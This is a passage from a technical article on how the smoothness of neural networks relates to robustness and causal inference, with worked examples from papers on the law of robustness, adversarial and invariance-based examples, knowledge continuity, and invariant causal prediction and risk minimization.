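For example, suppose there are 10,000 examples with d = 100 inputs each. A network needs about 10,000 weights to fit arbitrary labels, and with that many, its Lipschitz constant must be at least on the order of 10. With a million weights, the bound falls to about 1, the range the tents achieve. Fitting noise smoothly therefore takes about d times as many weights as just fitting it.

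By the same result, a network whose Lipschitz constant is well below √(nd/p) has not fitted the noise. To apply this, engineers need an upper bound on the constant, but the bounds they can compute for large networks are usually far too high. The numerical constants in the proof also weaken the result by a factor of 100 or more. And once a network has more than about nd weights, a small Lipschitz constant no longer rules out memorization.

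Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with experiments on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, though they call the comparison highly speculative. Each image has 784 pixels, but the images may vary along only 15 to 150 effective dimensions. If so, the formula implies that a smooth fit requires roughly one to ten million weights. In experiments by other researchers, accuracy under small, deliberately harmful changes to the images jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke take 200,000 to 3 million weights as the range in which smooth fits appear. The formula's estimate overlaps the upper part of that range, whereas the old rule of thumb of one weight per example gives 60,000, which is below it.

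Isoperimetry is the condition that smooth functions are nearly constant. It holds for normal distributions and for points spread evenly over a sphere, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without isoperimetry the bound weakens to the order of √(n/p), which does not grow with the number of inputs. In the example with 10,000 weights, the bound falls from 10 to 1. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) adds that isoperimetry improves on a standard inequality only for functions whose Lipschitz constant is below about √d.

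The theorem does not help in the thermometer example. For s = 1, even someone who knows both inputs cannot predict the shed's temperature with a mean squared error below 0.5. The non-causal predictor has exactly this error, so it has fitted no noise and the theorem does not limit how smooth it can be.

### Smoothness within a known causal structure

If researchers already know which variables affect which, a limit on steepness can help them estimate how large the effects are. *Partial Identification Using Neural Causal Models with Continuous Treatment* (Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis, 2024) studies this for neural causal models, the structural causal models that Xia and colleagues built from neural networks. When many such models fit the data and the known causal structure but imply different effects, researchers can search them for the smallest and largest effects and report the interval between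 those effects.

With continuous variables and limited data, no model can match the true distribution exactly, so the search has to accept models that come close. Tan and colleagues prove that if the networks can be arbitrarily steep, the interval may never shrink to the true effect, even with unlimited data and in cases where the exact distribution would determine that effect.

Their counterexample has a covariate X, a treatment T that people either receive or not, and an outcome Y. We can think of X as a health score and Y as a measure of recovery, leaving out some random noise with mean zero. In the true model, half of the patients have X = −1, and treatment raises their outcome from 0 to 1. The other half have X = 0, and treatment raises their average outcome from 1/3 to 3/5. The average effect is

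½·1 + ½·(3/5 − 1/3) = 19/30, or about 0.63.

A rival model is the same for patients with X = −1 but splits the others into two equal groups, one with X = 0 and one with X = δ, a tiny positive number. With or without treatment, the outcome is always 0 for patients at 0 and always 1 for patients at δ. Doctors treat half of the patients at 0 and three quarters of those at δ. Treatment now has no effect on these two groups, which make up half of all patients, so the average effect is 1/2.

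With eight patients in each of the two new groups, the doctors treat four at 0 and six at δ. Six of the ten treated patients (3/5) and two of the six untreated patients (1/3) have an outcome of 1. If δ is too small to notice, these proportions are the same as in the true model. The difference between 0 and δ acts as a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome, even though X is in the data.

As δ shrinks, the two distributions become arbitrarily close, but the effects remain 19/30 and 1/2. The outcome in the rival model has to rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of δ, so its slope is 1/δ. If the Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 10, δ must be at least 0.1, and with enough data, one can tell whether there are two groups or one.

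Tan and colleagues prove that a Lipschitz limit solves the problem in general. As the amount of data grows, the estimated lower end of the interval ends up between the true effect and a value slightly below the best possible lower bound. It converges to the true effect if the causal structure and the data determine that effect. However, the theorem requires a known limit on how steep the real mechanisms can be, and nobody can determine that limit from the data.

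In practice, the limit made less difference. As with Armstrong's network, training won't necessarily find a bad solution just because one exists. When Tan and colleagues tried both versions of the method on their counterexample, the intervals were similar for networks with 128 units per layer. With only three units per layer, the limited networks gave tighter but slightly biased intervals. A standard statistical estimator did better than the neural method.

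The theorem also takes the causal structure as given. A Lipschitz limit excludes the rival model because that model's outcome function is extremely steep, but it would not exclude a smooth model in which the thermometer warms the shed.

### Filling gaps in the data

Smoothness assumptions can also help when some kinds of people never receive a treatment. To estimate an average effect, researchers usually assume overlap, which *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) defines as everyone having a probability of treatment strictly between zero and one. If everyone or no one receives the treatment, researchers cannot determine the average effect without further assumptions (*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, 2025).

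Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume instead that the average outcome under treatment, m(x), has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. For a person x whom nobody would have treated, every comparable treated person xⱼ then gives a lower and an upper limit:

m(xⱼ) − L·(distance from x to xⱼ) ≤ m(x) ≤ m(xⱼ) + L·(distance from x to xⱼ).

The final range runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit. Suppose doctors give a drug only to people aged 70 or younger, and treated 70-year-olds score 10 on average on some scale. If the average score changes by at most 0.2 per year of age, treated 75-year-olds would score between 9 and 11 on average. We used the same reasoning to bound the correct answer between test points, but here the inputs are people.

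The data can refute a choice of L but cannot confirm it. Khan and colleagues tested their method on a yeast dataset with eight measurements per item, each between 0 and 1. Each action was a guess at an item's class, and the outcome was 1 if the guess was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The policy that collected the data never took actions that the policy under evaluation would have chosen less than 5% of the time.

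L = 2 seemed safe with 5,000 samples, because the fitted outcomes stayed within this limit in 99.5% of runs. With 10,000 samples they did so in only 10.6%, and the remaining runs had no valid interval. With L = 3, the fitted outcomes always stayed within the limit, and at 10,000 samples the interval covered the true value, to within 0.01, in 96.9% of runs. With L = 5, it did so in 98.4%. But L = 5 is a weak assumption, because it lets the average outcome go from 0 to 1 when a single measurement changes by 0.2.

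Even a limit that passes this check might fail where nobody received the treatment, so Khan and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the subject to choose the measurements and the distance. They also suggest varying L to see how much the conclusion depends on it. If the group without overlap is small, researchers may not need to assume smoothness. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the group is 5% of the population and the average effect on everyone else is 0.3. The overall average effect must then be between 0.235 and 0.335, whatever the effect in the small group.

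These bounds are causal only if treated and untreated people with the same measurements are otherwise comparable. If doctors prefer to treat patients who would recover anyway, and the data do not record the reasons for their choices, a smoothness assumption only extends a misleading correlation to new patients.

### Guessing the direction of cause and effect

Some methods do use a form of smoothness to infer which of two variables is the cause. They need some such assumption because general models with two variables are so flexible that data cannot reveal the causal direction, as *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) explains. *Distinguishing Cause from Effect Based on Exogeneity* (Zhang, Zhang and Schölkopf, 2015) likewise notes that methods based on structural equations have to impose substantial constraints or smoothness assumptions, and proposes avoiding these by testing a different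 condition.

In *Distinguishing Cause and Effect via Second Order Exponential Models*, Janzing, Sun and Schölkopf (2009) prefer the causal direction in which the distribution of each variable, given its causes, is smooth, meaning as spread out as its averages, variances and correlations allow. Suppose X is either 0 or 1, and the values of Y form two bell curves of equal width, one for each value of X. If X is the cause, it only shifts the average of Y. If Y is the cause, nothing explains the two bells, and it is a strange coincidence that X separates them so neatly. They therefore infer that X causes Y.

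In another example from Janzing and colleagues, Y forms a single bell curve and X is 1 whenever Y is above a threshold. The natural conclusion is that Y causes X. Suppose the threshold is one standard deviation above the average, so that X is 1 in about 16% of cases. If X were the cause, each value of X would produce a cut-off piece of a bell curve, and the pieces would form a whole curve only if X were 1 in exactly that share of cases. They regard such a coincidence as evidence against the causal direction that requires it. The mechanism they accept jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Their kind of smoothness is therefore very different from a small slope.

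*Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors* (2018) compares how well each variable predicts the other. Predicting the effect from the cause gives a smaller error than predicting the cause from the effect, if the relationship is almost free of noise and certain other assumptions hold.

Neither method can identify the right causal direction in the shed example. Suppose that X₁, N and M are all normally distributed with variance 1. After the outdoor and shed temperatures are rescaled to the same variance, each predicts the other with a mean squared error of 0.5, so comparing errors does not reveal the direction. The method of Janzing and colleagues cannot reveal it either, because every causal order fits equally well when all variables are normally distributed and can take any value. A reversed model, in which the thermometer reading sets the shed temperature and the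 shed temperature sets the outdoor temperature, is also an exact model of the data. Its slopes are 2/3 and 1/2, whereas both slopes in the true model are 1, so the reversed model is smoother.

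## Can a network be too smooth, and how should distance be measured?

A network that gives the same output for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and it is wrong most of the time. A network with a small nonzero constant also makes errors if the target changes faster than the network's output can. How small the constant can be without causing these errors depends on how we measure the distance between inputs, and no measure is obviously right for images or text.

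### Two lower bounds on the error

Suppose the correct answers at two inputs differ by D, and the inputs are a distance r apart. The outputs of a network with Lipschitz constant L differ by at most L·r. The errors at the two inputs have to make up the rest, so they add up to at least D − L·r, and the larger one is at least

(D − L·r)/2.

If D = 1, r = 0.05 and L = 10, the network is off by at least 0.25 at one of the two inputs, however long we train it. This lower bound on the error at the inputs falls as L rises, while the upper bound on the error between test points rises. Reducing L to get a better guarantee between test points may therefore reduce accuracy at the test points.

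If the target jumps, no finite L avoids the problem, but we can still ask how many inputs it affects. Suppose the target is 0 below a threshold and J above it. To be within e of the target on both sides, the output has to rise from at most e to at least J − e, which takes a distance of at least

(J − 2e)/L.

Everywhere in between, the error is larger than e. For J = 1, L = 10 and e = 0.1, this region is at least 0.08 wide. If the inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and the threshold is in the middle, the network is off by more than 0.1 for at least 8% of them. With L = 400, as in Armstrong's network, the minimum width is only 0.002. A region covering 8% of the inputs is easy to find, because fifty random tests would miss it only about 1.5% of the time.

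Many real mechanisms have thresholds. Water becomes about 8% less dense when it freezes. A nerve cell fires a full pulse once its voltage passes a certain level, and a fuse melts when the current is too high. Rules made by people often have sharp cut-offs too, such as a benefit that stops when someone earns a pound over the limit. Some of these changes are steep rather than true jumps, but the first bound covers them.

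A threshold in the mechanism does not always make the target jump, though. In the barometer model, a storm occurs if A + U is below 990. A forecaster who does not know the noise U can only give the chance of a storm, which changes by just 1/60 per hectopascal. The network therefore needs to be steep if U is an input and gentle if it is not.

Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, call a network "too Lipschitz" when its Lipschitz constant is so low that accuracy drops significantly. They also describe functions whose output must change by at least a certain amount for a given change in input. This requirement rules out a constant output, but if it applied to every input, the network would also have to react to irrelevant changes. For example, a storm forecast based on air pressure should not change when someone moves the barometer's needle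 by hand. We therefore need to know which changes a network ignores, and we can't learn that from a single number for its steepness.

### Ignoring the wrong changes

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which every input is a point in 500 dimensions, on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier tells the spheres apart by calculating each point's distance from the centre, but it leaves ten coordinates out of the calculation. Those ten usually contribute only about 2% of the squared distance, so the classifier is right on nearly all test points. Yet moving a typical inner-sphere point by about 0.7, in the ignored coordinates alone, can put it on the outer sphere without changing the output. The Lipschitz constant does not reveal this fault, because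 the calculated distance has a constant of 1 whether it uses 490 coordinates or all 500.

Trained networks have similar gaps. For *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that also runs backwards. It turns a photograph's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them as scores for the 1,000 classes and ignores the rest when classifying. They combined the scores of one photograph with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first.

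This network was about as accurate as ResNet-18, and a different search found such images for the larger ResNet-152, so the unusual design was not the cause. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the usual training error, which does not train a network to use further features once a few predict the class well. They call the result excessive invariance, which is called insensitivity here because the output does not respond to a change that matters.

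Their alterations could be of any size. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small alterations that turn one handwritten digit into another, within the limits used for "robust" networks. Many researchers were then training these networks to keep their answer whenever an image changes by less than a set amount.

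Their program took a digit and searched the training images for the closest one of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It altered the digit to look more like that image. One version of the program typically changed 25 of the 784 pixels. The other could change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Forty people labelled a mixture of original and altered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The researchers checked how often networks agreed with people about digits whose most common label had changed.

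| Alteration | Success with people | Agreement of an ordinary network | Agreement of five robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels | 55% | 80% | 27–58% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0–19% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8–27% |

The size of the gap depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. When Jacobsen and colleagues reported an earlier version of this experiment in 2019, their ordinary network's labels matched people's on only 54% of the few-pixel images and on none of the images with changes of up to 0.3, hardly better than the robust networks. In a more convincing experiment, Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks to resist larger and larger changes, and the networks' labels matched people's less and less often.

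Even a network with mathematically proven robustness often disagreed with people about the altered digits. Another team had proved that their network keeps the correct answer for 87% of test digits if no pixel changes by more than 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that a researcher had altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same even where the right answer has changed.

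Tramèr and colleagues use a small model, which I simplify here to two inputs, to explain why such networks do well on ordinary tests. The class is 1 or −1. The first input is always half the class, 1/2 or −1/2, and defines the right answer. The second input is almost unrelated to the class in general, but equals it 95% of the time in the tidied-up training data. To output the class, a network has to double the first input but can copy the second unchanged. The rule that uses the spurious second input therefore has half the Lipschitz constant of the correct rule, so the smoother rule is the wrong one, as in the thermometer example. Requiring the answer to stay the same under changes of more than 1/2 in each input rules out the correct rule and leaves the spurious one.

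### What later experiments found

These experiments used small networks and simple images, but later work has found the same conflict. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a network on digits with small, deliberately harmful changes. Its accuracy on such digits rose from 0% to 88.9%, but its agreement with people on digits altered into different digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of altered digits at once gave a better balance, 79% and 71%, but required people to label the altered digits. Retraining an ordinary network with the altering program's own labels reduced its accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%.

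*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) reports that vision models can stay almost equally confident along a path between two very different images. In robust models, the regions of nearly constant confidence extended far beyond the size of the image changes used in training.

The problem also occurs with much smaller changes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*) trained a network that classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 altered images that the network had got wrong. They concluded that 727 no longer fitted their original label. Some of these showed nothing recognizable, but in 39% of the 727 cases the network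 and most of the people chose the same new label.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the full set of altered images, assuming they would get all the others right. This figure is rough because it relies on three raters from the research team. But if it is even approximately correct, a network could score 100% on this test only by keeping the old label on images where people see something else, which would make it too insensitive.

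### A constant of 1 allows any boundary

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that a small Lipschitz constant need not make a classifier less accurate. Dividing all the classifier's scores by the same number above 1 lowers the constant without changing the decisions, as in the LHCb trigger. For two classes, the output can also be the distance to the boundary between them, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its sign gives the right class however jagged the boundary is.

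For example, if the threshold is at x = 0.5, the function is x − 0.5. It classifies every input correctly, even though no function with L = 1 can stay close to a target that jumps from 0 to 1. Béthune and colleagues also trained a network with a constant of at most 1 to reproduce a nearly fractal, snowflake-shaped boundary. Another such network memorized random labels, as the networks of Nolte and colleagues did.

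The argument is correct, but it applies only to decisions. Béthune and colleagues accept that a limited constant restricts networks that predict a quantity, so both lower bounds on the error still hold for those networks. The boundary a network learns also depends on a setting called the temperature, which multiplies the scores before the training error is calculated. In one example, a tenth of each class formed a separate small cluster. At low temperatures, which favour wide margins, the network treated these clusters as noise. Maximizing the average margin can be even worse, producing a classifier that is wrong almost half the time for some pairs of classes that do not overlap.

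The construction does not solve the problem of the altered digits either. The distance to the true boundary would be an ideal score, because it never guarantees the same answer for an image whose correct label has changed, but we would need to know where the boundary is to calculate it.

### Pixels, causal factors and units

All these results also depend on how the researchers measured distance. Jacobsen and colleagues show two altered versions of a photograph of a tennis ball. The first change is nearly imperceptible but measures 24.3 in straight-line distance between the lists of pixel values. The second replaces the ball with a strawberry but measures only 23.2. A network that ignores every change up to 24.3 will also ignore the change to a strawberry, and a smaller limit does not cover the imperceptible change. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) therefore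 divides the changes within a given distance into those that preserve the correct label and those that alter it, which requires someone to know the correct labels.

We could look for a better distance, under which two images with the same label are always closer than two with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because we could then classify any new image by finding the closest match among one example of each class. An imperfect distance may still be useful, but it will give wrong results for some images.

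Suppose a 1 is a vertical line of 20 black pixels. Moving it one pixel to the side changes 40 pixels, so the straight-line distance between the two images is √40, or about 6.3. Adding a bar of six pixels at the top turns the 1 into a 7, but the distance is only √6, or about 2.4. A natural alternative to pixel distance is to measure distance in the causes of an image, such as which digit the writer intended and where on the page they wrote it.

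One network's output rises from 0 to 1 when the 1 becomes a 7, and another's rises from 0 to 1 when the line shifts by one pixel. Per unit of pixel distance, the outputs change by 0.41 and 0.16 respectively, so the network that reacts to position looks smoother. If we instead measure distance in causal factors, counting a new digit as 1 and a one-pixel shift as 0.1, the outputs change by 1 and 10 per unit, and the network that reacts to the digit looks smoother. The ranking depends on which input changes we judge to be large.

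The choice of units raises the same problem, as the thermometer example showed. With L = 10 per metre, the region of large errors around a threshold is at least 8 centimetres wide, but with L = 10 per millimetre, it can be as narrow as 0.08 millimetres. Rosca and colleagues trained networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points. A network with L limited to 1 separated them poorly, but it did much better when they rescaled the data, which had the same kind of effect as raising the limit to 10. Physicists at LHCb could base the scale of each input on the detector's resolution, but photographs have no comparable standard.

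### Text and knowledge continuity

Text has no natural unit of distance. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, compare "I am happy" with "I am sad". The difference does not matter when the task is to identify sentence structure, but it reverses the answer when the task is to identify mood. No single distance between sentences can suit both tasks. Counting changed characters also fails for numbers, since 1.999 and 2.000 are almost equal but share no digits. Standard transformers also have no global Lipschitz constant.

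Sun and colleagues therefore replace both sides of the Lipschitz condition. Instead of the distance between two inputs, they use the distance between the activity the inputs produce in one of the network's hidden layers. Instead of the change in output, they use the change in loss, which is the training error on a single example. For two examples with losses ℓ and ℓ′ and hidden activity h and h′, they calculate

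|ℓ − ℓ′| / (distance between h and h′).

An example's volatility is the average of this ratio over the other examples. If the average volatility of all examples is below ε, the network has "knowledge continuity" at level ε in that layer.

Using the loss helps when the correct answer changes abruptly. If the network's answer changes at exactly the same point, its loss is low on both sides, so it can respond differently to "happy" and "sad" without counting as volatile.

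The guarantee is probabilistic. If two examples are less than δ apart in the hidden layer but their losses differ by more than η, the ratio of loss difference to distance is above η/δ. Since the average ratio is below ε, such pairs can make up at most a share εδ/η of all the pairs in the average. Sun and colleagues use this kind of argument to derive a bound for examples near any chosen set. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and η = 1, the limit is 5% of all pairs. If only 5% of pairs are less than δ apart, this limit allows every one of them to have losses that differ by more than η.

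Knowledge continuity also depends on how distance is measured. Sun and colleagues point out that if any two different inputs count as equally far apart, every sufficiently accurate network has knowledge continuity, so the guarantee becomes trivial. Even with ordinary distances, we can often cut the volatility to a tenth without changing the outputs, by multiplying a layer's activity by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten. A small distance in a hidden layer also may not correspond to a small edit of the text, and some hidden activity corresponds to no text at all.

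In practice, volatility was a useful but incomplete warning sign. Sun and colleagues tested language models that judge whether film reviews are positive, using a program that replaces words to cause mistakes. Average volatility explained 35% of the variation in how often these attacks succeeded. Adding volatility to the training error raised accuracy under attack from 47.9% to 75.1% for BERT and from 63.9% to 87.8% for GPT-2, both now old models. Accuracy on unaltered reviews also rose slightly. On questions that people had written to fool language models, most gains were below five percentage points, and accuracy fell in one of nine comparisons.

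Knowledge continuity does not distinguish causes from correlations, though. A network that forecasts storms from the reading on a working barometer has the same losses as one that uses the air pressure itself, so relying on the reading does not increase its volatility.

### Separating causes before certifying

*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) presents GLEAN, a method that first tries to remove spurious features. An encoder reduces an image to a shorter list of numbers that should represent only the causal factors, such as a digit's shape but not its colour, and a classifier uses this list to choose the label. To find the causal factors, the researchers train the network on data from several environments, which have different distributions, and penalize it if the same classifier is not the best one in all of them.

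To certify a decision, GLEAN adds random noise to the encoder's list many times and counts the classifier's answers. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability p, and the second most common has probability q. The majority answer then cannot change as long as the list moves by less than

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.12, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, this limit is about 0.28. The encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it cannot increase distances, and the same limit applies to changes in the image itself.

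Qiao and colleagues tested this on digits in two colours, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Each colour went with one group of digits in training and with the other group in the test. GLEAN classified 64.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 12.1% to 27.2% for four other certified methods. The other four did much worse than guessing because they relied on colour. When correct answers also had to be certified against changes of size 0.25, GLEAN scored 53.2% and the others at most 10.5%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the other methods were not designed to use differences between environments.

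Most of GLEAN's advantage came from those differences. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the penalty that compares environments, but only slightly when they removed the Lipschitz limit. The certificate also does not confirm that the encoder has found the causal factors, since an encoder that extracted only the colour could receive one just as easily. And because the final guarantee is again measured in pixel distance, it would still cover a small alteration that turns a 4 into a 9.

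## Does a prediction rule that holds across environments identify causes?

GLEAN's penalty compares environments, which are separate sources of data such as hospitals, countries or years. A spurious correlation often changes between environments, while the mechanism behind the outcome stays the same.

Such comparisons assume that changing one part of a system doesn't change the mechanisms of the other parts. Structural causal models include this assumption. The distribution of the outcome given all its direct causes is therefore the same in every environment, as long as nobody interferes with the outcome itself. In the thermometer example, the slope from the outdoor temperature to the shed's temperature stays at 1 whatever happens to the thermometer. A prediction rule is invariant across environments if the same rule is correct in all of them. Invariance is different from insensitivity, which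 a network can have even when it is wrong.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, run this reasoning backwards to find the direct causes of an outcome:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Test whether the outcome, given these inputs, has the same distribution in every environment. A quick version fits one linear regression to all the data and checks whether the residuals (actual minus predicted outcomes) have the same mean and variance everywhere.
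3. Repeat this for every possible set, including the empty one.
4. Name as causes only the inputs that belong to every accepted set.

Suppose we have data from two sheds. The outdoor temperature and both noise terms are normally distributed with variance 1. The sheds might differ in their weather, with average outdoor temperatures of 10 and 13 degrees, or in their thermometers, with error variances of 1 and 4. With unlimited data, the tests give these verdicts:

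| Inputs | Only the weather differs | Only the thermometer differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | reject | accept | reject |
| Outdoor temperature | accept | accept | accept |
| Thermometer reading | reject | reject | reject |
| Both inputs | accept | reject | reject |
| Named as a cause | outdoor temperature | none | outdoor temperature |

If only the weather differs, the best prediction of shed temperature from a reading of 11.5 is 11 in the colder place and 12 in the warmer one, so the reading fails on its own. The two inputs together pass, because their average is the best prediction in both places. If only the thermometer differs, the shed temperature has the same distribution in both places, so the empty set passes and the procedure identifies no cause.

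If each test wrongly rejects a true invariance at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that every input the procedure selects is a direct cause. The full set of direct causes is invariant, so it passes its test at least 95% of the time. Whenever it passes, any input common to all accepted sets must be a direct cause. The procedure can still miss causes, and with a single environment it selects none, since the empty set is then invariant.

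Researchers don't need to know what differs between the environments. But the guarantee holds only if the environment doesn't directly affect the outcome, no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its recorded causes, and the regression has the right form. It also requires that researchers not sort cases into environments by the outcome or anything it affects.

Peters and colleagues tried the procedure on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The normal samples formed one environment and the altered strains the other. The researchers checked each claim that one gene affects another against a strain that had not been used to produce the claim. Six of eight claims were correct, while random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time. Four other methods got one or two of their top eight right. Accuracy fell when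 the researchers accepted a looser fit from the model, with nine of 21 claims correct.

Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, extend the procedure to nonlinear relationships. They test whether the outcome still depends on the environment once the chosen inputs are known. One of their tests fits a flexible model to the pooled data and compares the distribution of its residuals across environments.

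They applied the extended procedure to national birth rates, with continents as environments. It accepted three sets:

- the death rate of children under five
- infant mortality, imports and the urban share of the population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per person

No input appears in all three sets, so the procedure identified no cause. But each set contains one of the two child mortality rates, which are highly correlated, so at least one of these rates is probably a direct cause if the assumptions hold. Heinze-Deml and colleagues also predicted how birth rates changed between 1973 and 2008 on a continent they had left out. Their prediction intervals were meant to cover at least 80% of the changes and covered 88%, while those from a standard model that used all the inputs covered 61%.

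### Invariant risk minimization

Testing every set is impossible for images. The 784 pixels of a handwritten digit form about 10^236 sets, and the causes of interest are not single pixels anyway. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train a network to find features for which one rule is best everywhere. Let Φ be the part of the network that turns an input into features, w the final step that turns features into a prediction, and Rₑ the average error in environment e. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the problem

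minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must also minimize Rₑ(w∘Φ) in each environment separately.

This is hard to solve, because every candidate for Φ raises a further minimization problem in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the network's output f by a number w and adds a penalty if any environment would gain from moving w away from 1:

minimize Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ·(slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)²].

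In the original thermometer example, the noise in the shed's temperature has variance 1 in one shed and 4 in the other. The best predictor for the first shed averages the two inputs. Its slope is 0 there but −1.5 in the second shed, which adds 2.25λ to the total. The causal predictor has a slope of 0 in both sheds. Invariant causal prediction would identify no cause, because the causal predictor's residuals also have variances of 1 and 4. IRM allows such changes in noise because it compares only average outcomes.

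Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured handwritten digits. The label was 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for 5–9, but they reversed a random 25% of the labels, so no rule based on shape can be right more than 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. A rule based on colour alone would score 85% in training and 10% in the test.

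| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

The IRM network lost only about four points in the test, even though its training data did not include the reversed colours. It learned to use mostly shape because the strength of the colour correlation differed between the two training environments.

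### Testing a network that is already trained

Testers can make the same comparison with a trained network if they have inputs and correct answers from several environments, preferably including some not used in training. If the network predicts a quantity, they compare its residuals between environments. If it is a classifier, they compare its calibration. Among cases given a probability of 0.7, for example, the share that belongs to the class should be the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted this share for their networks. The curves for different environments were closer together for the IRM network than for the ordinary one, but the IRM curves still differed, especially at extreme outputs, where there were few examples.

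*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* describes formal tests for classifiers. One compares the average residual across environments. Another, TRAM-GCM, predicts the outcome and the environment from the inputs and checks whether the two sets of residuals are related.

Suppose a network looks only at colour and gives every red digit a 0.85 probability of having label 1. The true share of red digits with label 1 is 80% in one training environment and 90% in the other. A standard test at the 5% level would detect this difference between environments about 30% of the time with 50 red digits from each, and almost always with 500 from each.

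Comparing the residuals alone can miss even a reversed relationship. In a simplified version of an example by Heinze-Deml and colleagues, the outcome is 2X + N in one environment and −X + N in the other, where X is equally likely to be positive or negative. The best single line for the pooled data has a slope of 0.5. Its residuals are 1.5X + N and −1.5X + N, which have the same distribution. Testers can catch this by also checking whether the residuals correlate with X within each environment.

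A rejection means that the network's errors depend on the environment. The network may be using a spurious feature, or the outcome's mechanism may differ between the environments, or an unrecorded cause may be more common in one of them. The network may also fit certain inputs poorly, and one environment may have more of those inputs.

Acceptance means only that testers found no such dependence in the data. A network that gives everyone the same probability passes if the outcome is equally common in every environment, so testers need to check accuracy too. The guarantee of invariant causal prediction does not apply when there is only one rule to test, because it comes from comparing all the accepted sets. For example, if only the weather differs between the sheds, a network that averages the outdoor temperature and the reading passes, even though the full procedure correctly leaves out the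 reading.

### Too few environments

Checking for invariance can't distinguish a causal relationship from a spurious correlation that is equally strong in every environment. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that even correlations that do change can combine into a rule that seems invariant. In the paper's model, some features have the same relation to the class in every environment, while d other features have a relation that changes. The paper proves that in the linear case, IRM's best solution is the right rule only if there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, the best solution uses the changing features.

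A prediction rule can hold across two environments even if it relies only on features whose relation to the class changes. Suppose that for one class, two such features average 3 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 3 in the second. For the other class the signs are reversed, and the noise is the same throughout. The sum of the features averages 4 for the first class and −4 for the other in both environments, so a rule based on the sum holds in both. But that rule would be wrong most of the time in a third environment where the averages for the first class were −3 and −1.

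Photographs may have hundreds of such features, but few datasets have hundreds of environments. A year earlier, however, Arjovsky and colleagues had reported that two environments were often enough in their experiments. They believe that in such problems only the causal features can give the same average outcome in both environments. The theorem shows that this cannot be true of every problem, but not how often it is true of real ones.

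For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a rule that uses only the stable features on inputs near the training data and all the features on other inputs. With 100 changing features, the rule can match the ideal one on all but about four in a million training examples, so its IRM penalty is very small. In a sufficiently distant environment where the correlations are strongly reversed, it is wrong at least about 97% of the time. Like Armstrong's network, this rule was built by hand, and the proof does not show that training would find it. But a tester who compared only the training environments would have almost no chance of noticing the problem.

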